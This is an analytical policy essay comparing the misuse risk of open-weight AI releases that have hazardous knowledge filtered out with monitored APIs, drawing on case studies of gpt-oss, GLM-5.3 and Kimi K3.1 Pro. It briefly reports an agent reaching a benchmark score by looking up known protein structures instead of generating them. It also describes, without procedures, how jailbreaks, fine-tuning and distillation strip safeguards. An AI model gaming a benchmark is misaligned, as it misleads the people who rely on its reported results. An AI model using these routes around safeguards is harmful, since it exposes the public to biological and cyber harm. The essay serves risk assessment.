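Expert forecasts give a rough estimate of what safeguards might achieve together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4 per cent if leading models had to keep their weights closed and resist jailbreaks, and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. On these estimates, the measures together would remove almost 90 per cent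 of the increase. We can't tell how much of that reduction would come from closed weights, and DNA screening would also protect against misuse of an open model.

### Which inputs anyone has measured

| Input | Closest measurement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of misusers in each group | Population estimates, such as Righetti's | How many of these people would try |
| Chance of bypassing an API | Hours that paid testers needed to find a jailbreak | How many real misusers would persist or find one that others had shared |
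| Chance of a ban | Accounts that developers caught | How many they missed |
| Chance of restoring knowledge | Computing costs and a few expert attempts | Success rates for novices and the cost of good data |
| Reach of a restored copy | Downloads of models without refusals | Demand for restored hazardous knowledge |
| Time to patch | A few incidents, from hours to weeks | How long weaknesses go unnoticed |
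| Uplift | Trials with novices | How far the results carry over to real attacks |

The uplift trials are the most direct of these measurements, but their results are hard to convert into risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial in which novices using AI were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only an internet search. Accuracy on knowledge tasks does not establish laboratory skill, and forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that even a fivefold uplift in a laboratory trial would only double the likelihood of an outbreak. Tse and colleagues add that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with the tools people already have, so they cannot measure uplift properly.

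Developers also disagree about which attackers to count. Zhang compared 12 companies' safety policies and found that some specified an attacker's education, time and budget, while others used undefined labels such as "low-skilled". Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published such descriptions, although they cannot correct a bad assumption after release.

An API developer could measure several of the missing inputs by running the tests that Clymer and colleagues describe, including the separate test for bans. Before release, an open-weight developer could pay people with different levels of skill to try to restore the knowledge, and record how many succeed. This would not measure how many people a restored copy would reach, because that depends on what others do once they have the weights.

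## Whether the two risks can be put on one scale

The worked comparison estimated the risk of both releases in expected deaths, although nobody has measured most of its inputs. Some would object to the scale itself, because removing knowledge from a model and monitoring its users are such different kinds of protection that perhaps no number can represent both. If so, it may make no sense to ask whether an open release is as safe as a monitored API.

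### What it means to lack a common scale

In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Ruth Chang calls two things incommensurable if no single unit can measure the value of both. They are incomparable if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other comparative relation holds between them. Incomparable things are also incommensurable, but we can often rank two things even when no unit measures both. For example, no unit measures both justice and mercy, but a policy of proportionate punishment does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden letting one driver off.

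Chang adds that things can be compared only in some particular respect. Here, that respect is safety from mass harm. An open release could be better for research and still be worse for safety.

People who call the two risks incommensurable may mean any of three things:

- Nobody has a shared measure yet. This is a claim about the evidence, and better experiments could change it.
- No shared measure is possible. This would be true even if we knew everything about both releases.
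- The API is safer, however much knowledge the developer removes. This claim ranks the two releases, so anyone who makes it has already compared them.

The claim that the API is always safer resembles what the philosopher James Griffin called trumping, in which any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out that one value can trump another even when both can be measured precisely. Someone who thinks that a developer's control trumps knowledge removal therefore needs to defend the weight they give to control, and cannot just argue that the two risks have no common scale.

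The two risks can be compared, at least in extreme cases. An open-weight model that can barely write a paragraph is obviously safer than an API model that has knowledge of advanced virology and whose safeguards have all failed. If the two kinds of release are ever incomparable, it must be in closer cases.

Philosophers test whether two options can be ranked by imagining a small improvement to one of them. Suppose that neither a well-filtered open model nor a well-run API seems safer than the other, and the developer then improves the filter slightly. If the two had been equally safe, the open model would now be safer, but most people would hesitate to say so. This hesitation may mean that neither option was safer and that they weren't equally safe either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a simpler explanation, which is that we don't know enough to rank them. That seems more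 likely here, because few of us would still be unsure which was safer if we knew how many people would die as a result of each release.

Even then, people could still disagree. One person might care only about expected deaths, while another also wants someone to remain accountable for the model, whether or not this saves lives. No experiment can settle how many lives accountability is worth. But most of the case for keeping control over a model is that control prevents harm, and the harm prevented can in principle be counted.

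### The argument that removal can never be enough

The best argument for the API combines three premises:

1. Removing knowledge limits what a model can do, whereas monitoring, bans, patches and revocation deal with people and events.
2. For mass harm, most of the risk comes from failures that nobody foresaw.
3. After an open release, the developer cannot respond to such failures.

The conclusion is that no amount of removal can make up for the loss of control.

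The premise about capability and people doesn't rule out a common scale, though it is broadly right. Classifiers are a partial exception to it because, like removal, they limit the answers a user can get. Epidemiologists can compare vaccines, which change people's immunity, with quarantine, which changes their movements, by counting the infections each prevents. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* similarly starts from specific catastrophic outcomes and assesses how much an AI model would contribute to causing them.

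Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024, in *AI safety is not a model property*, that the danger of an answer usually depends on context that the model lacks. A phishing email can look like ordinary marketing, and the harmful part may be a link that the attacker adds later. They concluded that the main defences should be outside the model, for example in email filters. This is a good reason to doubt that a developer can make a model safe just by changing its weights, and a reason to compare whole releases, including who can use the model and what other defences exist. Their argument is weaker for detailed instructions for making a virus more transmissible, which are dangerous in far more contexts than a persuasive email is, so it makes more sense to leave them out of a model.

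### Failures that nobody foresaw

Unforeseen failures plausibly account for most of the risk of mass harm. Suppose attacks can kill between 100 people and 1 billion, and the chance of an attack killing more than a given number falls tenfold each time that number rises tenfold. Each tenfold range of death tolls then contributes equally to expected deaths, and there are seven such ranges. If we have evidence only about attacks that kill up to 10,000 people, it covers two of the seven. The other five ranges, which contain events that nobody has observed, account for about 71 per cent of expected deaths.

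A total like this is very hard to estimate, but it is still a single quantity, and the total for an API is hard to estimate for the same reason. The premise therefore supports the claim that nobody has a shared measure yet, but it does not show that one is impossible.

Removing hazardous knowledge from a model limits the damage from some surprises, including new jailbreaks, but not from surprises that undermine the removal itself. Examples include a topic the filter missed, an easier way to restore the knowledge, or the progress in agents that led O'Brien to reconsider filtering.

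Hosting has not prevented unexpected incidents either. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems. The model had no customers, so customer bans could not have prevented the breach.

### How much a host gains from being able to respond

An open-weight developer can do little once people have the weights, but others can still respond to misuse. DNA suppliers can screen orders more strictly, and software companies can fix the flaws that a model finds. These defences work whether the model is open-weight or behind a monitored API.

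A host's ability to respond is most valuable if the host gets a warning before the worst happens. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, treats misuse of API models as relatively low-stakes on the grounds that small-scale misuse would probably come to light before large-scale misuse happened, and the developer could then withdraw the model.

That is reasonable for cyber attacks, which are common and vary widely in scale. It is less convincing for biology, where the first successful misuse might cause an epidemic that withdrawing the model would not stop. A host would have to catch the people responsible during their preparations, which could take months. The ability to withdraw a model therefore helps most clearly against cyber misuse, which knowledge removal does least to prevent. In biology, knowledge removal works better and the host depends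 more on monitoring.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Being able to withdraw a model matters less when the model is less likely to be dangerous, and the premises do not show that this likelihood must stay above any particular level. But the premises do give developers good reason to require much stronger evidence before publishing weights than before opening an API.

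### A model with nothing left to guard

Suppose a filtered model gave no useful help with a mass attack, even after the best-equipped attacker had done everything possible to change it. A host's logs, bans and patches would then not prevent any such attacks, and publishing the weights would not increase the risk of one. If a model like this is possible, keeping control of a model does not always reduce risk more than removing its hazardous knowledge.

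Taken literally, the condition is probably impossible to meet. Casper and colleagues write that, with enough fine-tuning on enough data, people can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can only hope to make this difficult enough to deter attackers. But an attacker with that much data and computing power might not need the published weights. A more realistic condition is that the weights would save an attacker little work compared with starting from another available model.

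A developer could test this by giving two teams the same data and budget, with one starting from the new weights and the other from an existing open model. OpenAI's fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss-120b, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), were a partial version of this comparison. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that it is still unclear how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering, so we can say what an open release would have to achieve but don't yet know how to verify that it has.

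### When hosting fails to keep control

The case for hosting also assumes that the host keeps control of what its model can do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights misses the real problem, because researchers have used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, as well as from open ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a similar attack on a closed model but concludes that the problem is far cheaper to exploit, and irreversible, when the weights are public.

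The two risks are also linked. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, and that these weaknesses are harder to find through a monitored API. An open release can therefore make other companies' APIs less safe, and an estimate that covers only misuse of the open model would leave out this effect.

The two releases can be compared on one scale, the probability that a full-knowledge copy of the model becomes public. For a hosted model, this happens if someone steals the weights, which ends the host's control completely, and publishes them. Suppose the chance of this is 2 per cent each year and the model remains dangerous for three years. The chance over the whole period is then 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent. For a filtered open model, it happens if someone restores the missing knowledge and publishes the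 result. On this measure, the open release is safer only if the chance of that is below 5.9 per cent over the same three years. Nobody knows the actual probability for either release.

The example leaves out thieves who keep the weights to themselves. A government that stole a model would probably keep it private to preserve its advantage over rivals. That would give the full model to one capable group, whereas a published restored copy would be available to everyone. A host can also keep improving its security for as long as it has the weights, but after release an open-weight developer can't make the missing knowledge any harder to restore.

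### Rebuilding a tool that its developer withheld

People may also be able to get a withheld capability without stealing anything, by building their own version from a published description. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, tested whether coding agents could do this with three biological AI tools. Each agent had the tool's training data or a close substitute and 12 hours with one graphics chip, but no internet access. Each of four agents made three attempts per tool with the abstract of the paper describing it and three with the full text.

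| Tool | Was its code public? | Result, compared with the original tool's score | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commercially sensitive tool that designs molecules | No | Every agent averaged between 99 and 102 per cent | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which finds amino-acid sequences to fit a protein's shape | Yes | With the paper, agents averaged from 77 to 110 per cent | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, tested only on generating protein backbones | Yes | No clear success | $31.24 |

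A score above 100 per cent does not mean that the agent built a better tool, because each score covers only one function and the agents were optimising for a measure that the original developers had less reason to focus on. On RFdiffusion3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100 per cent, but only by looking up known protein structures instead of generating new ones.

Access to the full paper made little difference. It raised the average ProteinMPNN score by 7.7 percentage points and did not help with the molecule tool. Some agents may have remembered ProteinMPNN from training, since an automated review found signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts, compared with 3 of 24 for the molecule tool. The molecule tool results are therefore better evidence that agents can rebuild a tool rather than recall it. But it was also the simplest of the three tools, and its score measured whether its molecules were chemically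 valid, not whether they had any biological effect.

The experiment gives good reason to doubt that a developer can control a small biology tool just by keeping its code private. It does not show that anyone could rebuild a leading language model, which would take far more computing power. The agents also received the training data, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues think their results support more research into controlling access to data.

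Two of the agents, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, were open-weight models, and they did about as well as the closed ones on the molecule tool. Claude Fable 5 refused to take part. A host can therefore stop its own model from rebuilding someone else's restricted tool, but this achieves little if an open-weight agent can do the same work.

### One scale, with lower thresholds for open weights

Tse and colleagues take a middle position in their November 2026 framework. They judge open and closed models against the same unacceptable outcomes, but think an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

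One approach is to consider four things: the setting in which people use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A release is unacceptable when the combined risk from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. For a hosted model, a developer can assess capability with the safeguards on, as customers will use it. For an open model, the developer has to assess the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights, so the same model could be acceptable behind an API but unacceptable as a download.

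Tse and colleagues also think that estimates of the remaining risk should carry wider uncertainty for open weights, because nobody can be sure how long the safeguards will last. That wider uncertainty alone can change a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer will release a model only if the risk is very unlikely to exceed 1 unit. It estimates the API's risk at 0.5 units and thinks the true figure could be up to 1.5 times as high, which gives 0.75. It estimates the open release's risk at 0.3 units but thinks the true figure could be five times as high, which gives 1.5. The open release fails the test despite its lower central estimate. Irreversibility can therefore count heavily against an open release without making the two risks impossible to compare.

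The result then puts the release in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, provided that even versions others have modified to be harmful pose an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by offering an API while it evaluates the weights. In the red zone, it should suspend the release.

This is the most useful published approach, but it doesn't settle the hardest question, which is how much lower the thresholds should be. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement and give no figure. A developer that wants to publish a model could therefore choose a small reduction, and Z.AI, which helped write the framework, publishes open-weight models itself. Under the framework, the same capability can also be acceptable in a resilient society and unacceptable in a fragile one. But people anywhere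 can download an open-weight model, so its developer would have to consider the least prepared countries as well as its own.

Özcan and colleagues similarly propose that the degree of openness should depend on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular context. This approach can be no more reliable than the evidence used to demonstrate safety.

### Company policies and the EU code

Company policies mostly treat the type of release as one factor in a single assessment of risk. Meta first assesses a model without its safeguards, then judges the risk that remains for the planned deployment. It says the same standards apply to open releases, controlled APIs and closed releases. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI estimates how likely severe harm is in the context of deployment, taking safeguards into account. These can include classifiers and bans for an API, but the estimate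 for an open release should count only safeguards that attackers cannot easily remove.

| Policy | What it assesses | How the type of release matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | Whether the risk exceeds what society can absorb | Lower capability thresholds and wider uncertainty for open weights |
| Meta | Whether a model would contribute substantially to a catastrophic outcome | The company updates its safety report if a closed model becomes an open release |
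| OpenAI | Whether safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently | The safeguards that count depend on the deployment |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk from general-purpose models | Major changes to a model can make the person who modified it responsible as a provider |

Under the EU code, as Tse and colleagues describe it, providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk should evaluate and attack their own models, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. An open-weight developer can run the tests as well as a host can, but without logs it will have more trouble learning of incidents. The rule about modified models could apply to a laboratory that restored a model's virology knowledge and published the result, but someone who intended misuse would probably ignore it.

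None of these policies treats the two releases as impossible to compare. But because they use words such as "substantially" and "sufficiently", the company decides how much knowledge removal makes up for the loss of monitoring, and it usually has a commercial interest in the answer. The policies can also change. Axios reported that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August 2026, after deciding that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of cyber capability.

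### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

These questions became a public dispute in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the dispute to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the leading American ones. On 24 July, amid reports that US officials might restrict Chinese models, a group of companies published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories at first, and PPC Land later counted 77. Google and OpenAI signed, which left Anthropic as the only frontier lab that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

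The letter concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". It also warns that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. With open weights, many more people could look for flaws, and defenders could use models as capable as the attackers'.

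Amodei replied three days later in a post on Anthropic's website, denying that the company had ever called for a ban on open-weight models and describing those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. Amodei instead wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Open weights could be riskier, in Amodei's view, because developers cannot easily monitor or withdraw them, but testing should determine whether they are and whether developers can reduce the risk. The post mentions modular training, the approach behind GRAM, as one promising method.

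Neither Nvidia nor Anthropic said that the two risks could not be measured on one scale, or that an API must always be safer. Both had commercial reasons for their positions, since Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

Their main disagreement was about defence. Amodei doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as the worrying case. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine could take years. The letter's argument is more convincing for software, where a defender can use a model to find and fix flaws.

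Amodei wanted testing before release to settle this question too, but it can settle only part of it. Tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker or a vaccine researcher. Comparing the two releases also requires estimates that tests can't provide, such as how quickly factories could produce a vaccine and how many people would take it.

The benefit to defenders also depends on what the developer has removed. An open-weight model without virology knowledge would give a vaccine laboratory much less help with virology, so the letter's argument is weakest for the knowledge that developers most want to filter out. The argument is strongest for cyber skills, because filtering out knowledge barely affects them, but releasing a model with those skills would also help attackers.

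## How developers have decided real open releases

Amodei wanted tests to determine which weights are safe to publish. Four developers have explained what they tested before an open release and what they compared the results with. None justified the release by claiming it would be as safe as serving the model through a monitored API.

| Release | What the developer left out | What it compared the model with |
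|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, August 2025) | Some text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A hosted OpenAI model, and existing open models |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines, July 2026) | No announced removal | Existing open models |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI, August 2026) | No announced removal, and extra practice at finding software flaws | No stated standard |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, autumn 2026) | Cyber material from the later stages of training | The most capable closed models |

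### gpt-oss and the argument from weakness

According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI filtered the model's pretraining data with tools it had first built for GPT-4o. But the decision to publish rested mainly on tests, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, in which OpenAI's researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as possible before its release.

For biology, OpenAI's researchers used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss on tasks related to creating a biological threat, with a web browser available. For cyber, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its High level of capability in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss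 might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier.

The main argument is a chain of two inequalities:

gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning < o3 < High capability

OpenAI's argument does not include classifiers, monitoring or bans, because they have little to prevent if the model is weak even without them. To argue that removing knowledge compensates for the lack of these safeguards, a developer would start with a model that is dangerous without them, then show that the removal prevents as much harm as they would have. OpenAI did not need to show this, and its argument would hold equally well if it had filtered nothing.

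OpenAI found that filtering did little, which is hard to reconcile with the results of *Deep Ignorance* and of Chen and colleagues. The browser may partly explain this, since a filtered model that can look up virology papers recovers some of what the filter removed. The models also differed greatly in size and training, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they suggest that a filter that works on a 7-billion-parameter research model may not work on a commercial one.

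The argument depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly, since the company could not correct a mistake in downloaded copies of gpt-oss. It also stops working as models improve. For example, OpenAI could not justify publishing the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra by arguing that the model is too weak to matter.

### Inkling and the other open models

Thinking Machines used existing open-weight models as its baseline for Inkling. Its own tests covered dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it, many other kinds of misuse, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Thinking Machines reports that the results were similar to those of other open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release, including FAR.AI on weapons and cybersecurity and Apollo Research on deceptive behaviour.

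Like OpenAI, Thinking Machines ran a worst-case fine-tuning study. It did not treat matching other open models as enough, and also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or its ease of customisation, would make an existing harmful capability easier to use. That is a sensible addition, because two models with the same test scores can differ a lot in how much work they save someone misusing them.

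The company was more cautious about knowledge removal than some of the researchers who study it. It described reducing dangerous capabilities through data curation or later training as "an active research question rather than an established solution". Its case for releasing Inkling therefore did not rely on removal, and does not support publishing a much stronger model with the dangerous knowledge filtered out.

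### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.AI had a harder decision, because its model had become better at hacking than the company had planned. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights to strengthen the safeguards first. It published them on Hugging Face on 28 August, later than it had planned. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, write that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then the company opened broader access and the API, and it released the weights last, after finishing its safety evaluations.

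The company's own test results show the reason for caution. With a two-hour limit, the model scored 105 on ExploitGym, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2. With six hours, it scored 130, compared with 39. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, *GLM-5.3* reports that the model scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it remained behind both at exploiting flaws.

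*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, confirms that the gains came partly from exercises Z.AI added to the training, which rewarded the model for finding flaws. Retraining the model without those exercises would have been the simplest way to reduce the hazard, but it would have taken much longer than two weeks and produced a weaker product.

Strengthening the safeguards was quicker but is a poor substitute in an open release. Within weeks, other people were sharing versions of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed. Giving security partners early access probably did more good, because anything they learned about the model's abilities, and any fixes they made with its help, remained useful after the weights were released.

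### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing cyber data

Of the four releases, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro comes closest to replacing monitoring with the removal of hazardous knowledge. During training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. The company attributed some of this ability to security material in the general text used for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and some to security tasks in reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

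This differs from filtering the pretraining data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so the model presumably retained whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining.

Moonshot measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for the other models Moonshot tested.

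| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |

Removing the security material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the version with that material had gained 57.2 points on K3, and removal reduced the gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. The model made the rest of the gain without the material, which is the best evidence so far that hacking skill comes largely with general programming skill. Some of the remaining gain may instead have come from security material that the filter missed.

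The limit of three attempts also makes removal look more effective than it would be against a patient attacker. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the released model would solve 1 − 0.19^(5/3), or about 94 per cent, in five attempts, which is more than the other version solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and some may be beyond the released model however often it tries. Still, someone running the weights privately can make as many attempts as their budget allows without anyone noticing.

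AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), a Reuters report, has an accurate headline, but someone who read only the headline might not guess that the new model solved more than twice as many tasks as the old one. The article also mentions that, a week earlier, China had proposed export controls on AI tools for creating malware and finding software flaws, so Moonshot may have had a regulatory reason to publicise the reduction in hacking ability.

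### Which frontier counts

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that defenders could use the model to check old software that rarely gets a security review, and that cyber capabilities should spread gradually.

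Moonshot's standard is much looser than the one Thinking Machines used, because it compares a model's abilities with the absolute frontier, which includes hosted models, and ignores the safeguards around those models. An open model could therefore meet the standard while giving every misuser an ability that was previously available only under supervision.

By the other standard, removing the security material may have mattered more. On Moonshot's test, the version with that material would have beaten DeepSeek's model, while the released version scored below it. If those scores are representative, the removal kept Moonshot from setting a new high for open models, though the released model's skill was still high in absolute terms.

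The outside tests suggest a larger step. In July, the UK and US government institutes tested the earlier Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. They estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. On 41 exploit-development tasks, K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, while the strongest closed models did so 20 times on average with their safeguards off.

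TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that K3.1 Pro was available to download from Hugging Face. A month later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level, although neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June and is no longer Anthropic's most capable model.

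These tests differ from Moonshot's, so they do not show that its scores were wrong, but they make its claim about staying behind the closed models less reassuring. By November, an attacker who had lost access to Mythos 5 when Anthropic suspended it in June could download a comparable model that no one can suspend, even though its developer had deliberately removed cyber data.

Moonshot's own API would not have been a demanding standard for K3.1 Pro either. NIST reports that the safeguards on the earlier K3 did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations in the institutes' tests. If a developer's hosted model already helps with such work, publishing the weights gives up less protection only because there was less to lose. Showing that an open model is as safe as an API therefore means little unless the API is well run.

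### What a stage can reveal

Z.AI and Moonshot both offered access to their models before publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend considering staged access like this before full publication. In principle, a developer could host a filtered model first, use the logs to check how well the filter works, and publish the weights only if the results are good.

Hosting the model helps the developer find gaps in the filter, because virologists who use it for ordinary work will soon discover which subjects it handles badly and which it handles suspiciously well. Their complaints would also help the developer estimate how many legitimate users would want to restore the missing knowledge, which affects the chance that one of them will publish a restored copy.

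But the developer has to host the weights in a way that produces evidence relevant to an open release. If classifiers block most hazardous requests, the logs won't show how the model would have answered them. The developer could run the blocked requests privately, without classifiers, and have experts judge the answers. A low rate of successful jailbreaks would be almost no evidence about the open release, because people using the open weights wouldn't need a jailbreak.

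Thinking Machines lists hosted fine-tuning among the possible stages, which could provide evidence that question-and-answer access cannot. If the developer let vetted testers try to restore the missing knowledge on its own servers, it could record how much data and how many attempts they needed. Public fine-tuning would add evidence about what ordinary customers do to a model, but it would also let misusers try to restore the knowledge before the developer had decided whether to release the weights.

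An API stage without incidents is much weaker evidence. K3.1 Pro spent less than two weeks on Moonshot's API before the weights came out. In the earlier invented example, ten well-resourced actors try to misuse a model each year. If their attempts are spread evenly, there is a 68 per cent chance that none of them will try in a given fortnight, so an absence of incidents would hardly distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. A longer stage would help, but misusers who know that the weights are coming have every reason to wait for them and avoid the API's logs.

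No stage can show what people will do with the weights several years later, when they have better agents, cheaper computing and newly published data. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers test a model again whenever its form of release changes, instead of relying on earlier assessments. For the move from an API to a download, that means testing what a capable team can do to the weights, even if the API logs were reassuring.

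Staging can also give defenders time to prepare, since software companies with early access can find and repair flaws before everyone else gets the same tool. How long a developer can usefully wait depends on its rivals. In July, AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in offensive cyber tasks. If another developer is about to publish a comparable model, delaying a release for a year gains little. But two weeks is short for organisations that need months to update their systems.

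The developer also has to be willing to withhold the weights. Moonshot promised them "by Nov 4" on the day it launched the API, which left it little room to respond if problems emerged. Z.AI let its own date slip, which suggests it was prepared to wait at least a little. A developer could make the API-only stage more credible by announcing beforehand which results would lead it to delay or cancel publication, and by letting an outside evaluator judge those results.

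### Releasing two versions

A developer could also keep the full model behind an API for vetted users and publish a version with the hazardous knowledge removed. In an experiment, Moonshot showed that this is possible for a large commercial model by training one version with the security material and one without. Modular pretraining might eventually make the second version cheap to produce.

A vaccine laboratory that can use the full model through the API has less reason to restore the missing virology in the open one, so it is less likely to publish a restored copy by accident. API access also makes it easier for the developer to remove a whole field from the public model instead of a narrow topic, because legitimate specialists can still use the full model.

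A developer with both versions can measure the effect of removal. It could give two similar groups of people the same papers and the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous project, then let one group use the full model and the other the reduced one. In an earlier hypothetical example, a person with the papers succeeded 6 per cent of the time with a filtered agent and 8 per cent with a full one. Detecting that difference would take about 2,500 people in each group by the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference). A practical trial would therefore have to measure progress on easier steps, where more people succeed.

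The API logs would be less informative because they would record vetted scientists using the full model. Their good behaviour does not show what anonymous people would do with the reduced one.

A two-version release also has the weaknesses of both versions. Someone can steal the full model's weights from behind the API, or restore the missing knowledge in the open model. The API can make restoration easier, because a dishonest vetted user could fine-tune the open model on the full model's virology answers and avoid much of the work of finding and preparing papers. The developer might notice this in the logs, since collecting enough answers usually takes many requests, but it could not withdraw the resulting model.

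Giving vetted users the full model and everyone else an open version with the hazardous knowledge removed could still be worthwhile for biology, because removal might make a large difference to the open version and few people need the full one. The approach looks less promising for cyber. By Moonshot's numbers, vetted users would get a model that solves 90.5 per cent of the exploit tasks, and everyone else would get one that solves 81 per cent.
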